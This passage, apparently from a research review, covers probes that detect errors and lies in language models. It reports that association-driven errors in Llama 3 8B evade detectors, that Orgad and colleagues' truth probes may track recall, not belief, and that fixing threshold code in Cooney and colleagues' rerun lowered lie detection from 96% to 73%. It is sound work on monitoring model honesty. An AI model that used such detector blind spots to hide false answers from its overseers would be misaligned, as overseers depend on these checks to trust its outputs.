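To test this, they blocked the path by which information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. They classed an error as driven by an association if the change was larger than the average for right answers. About 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors met this test, and such errors were more common for well-known subjects. Methods for detecting errors separated the other errors from right answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUC was only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors driven by an association.

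This limits what Orgad and colleagues' probes can show. They had already found that probes trained on one kind of task rarely outperformed the output scores alone on another kind, and concluded that models have no single internal signal for truth. If a probe mostly detects recall, it may label a familiar falsehood as true and a correct guess as false. A researcher who treated the probe's output as the model's belief could then mistake the correct guess for a lie.

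How researchers set a probe's threshold can change how many lies it detects. Cooney and colleagues reran an earlier study whose probe had reportedly detected at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. After they fixed a problem in the code that set the threshold, the probe detected 73%.
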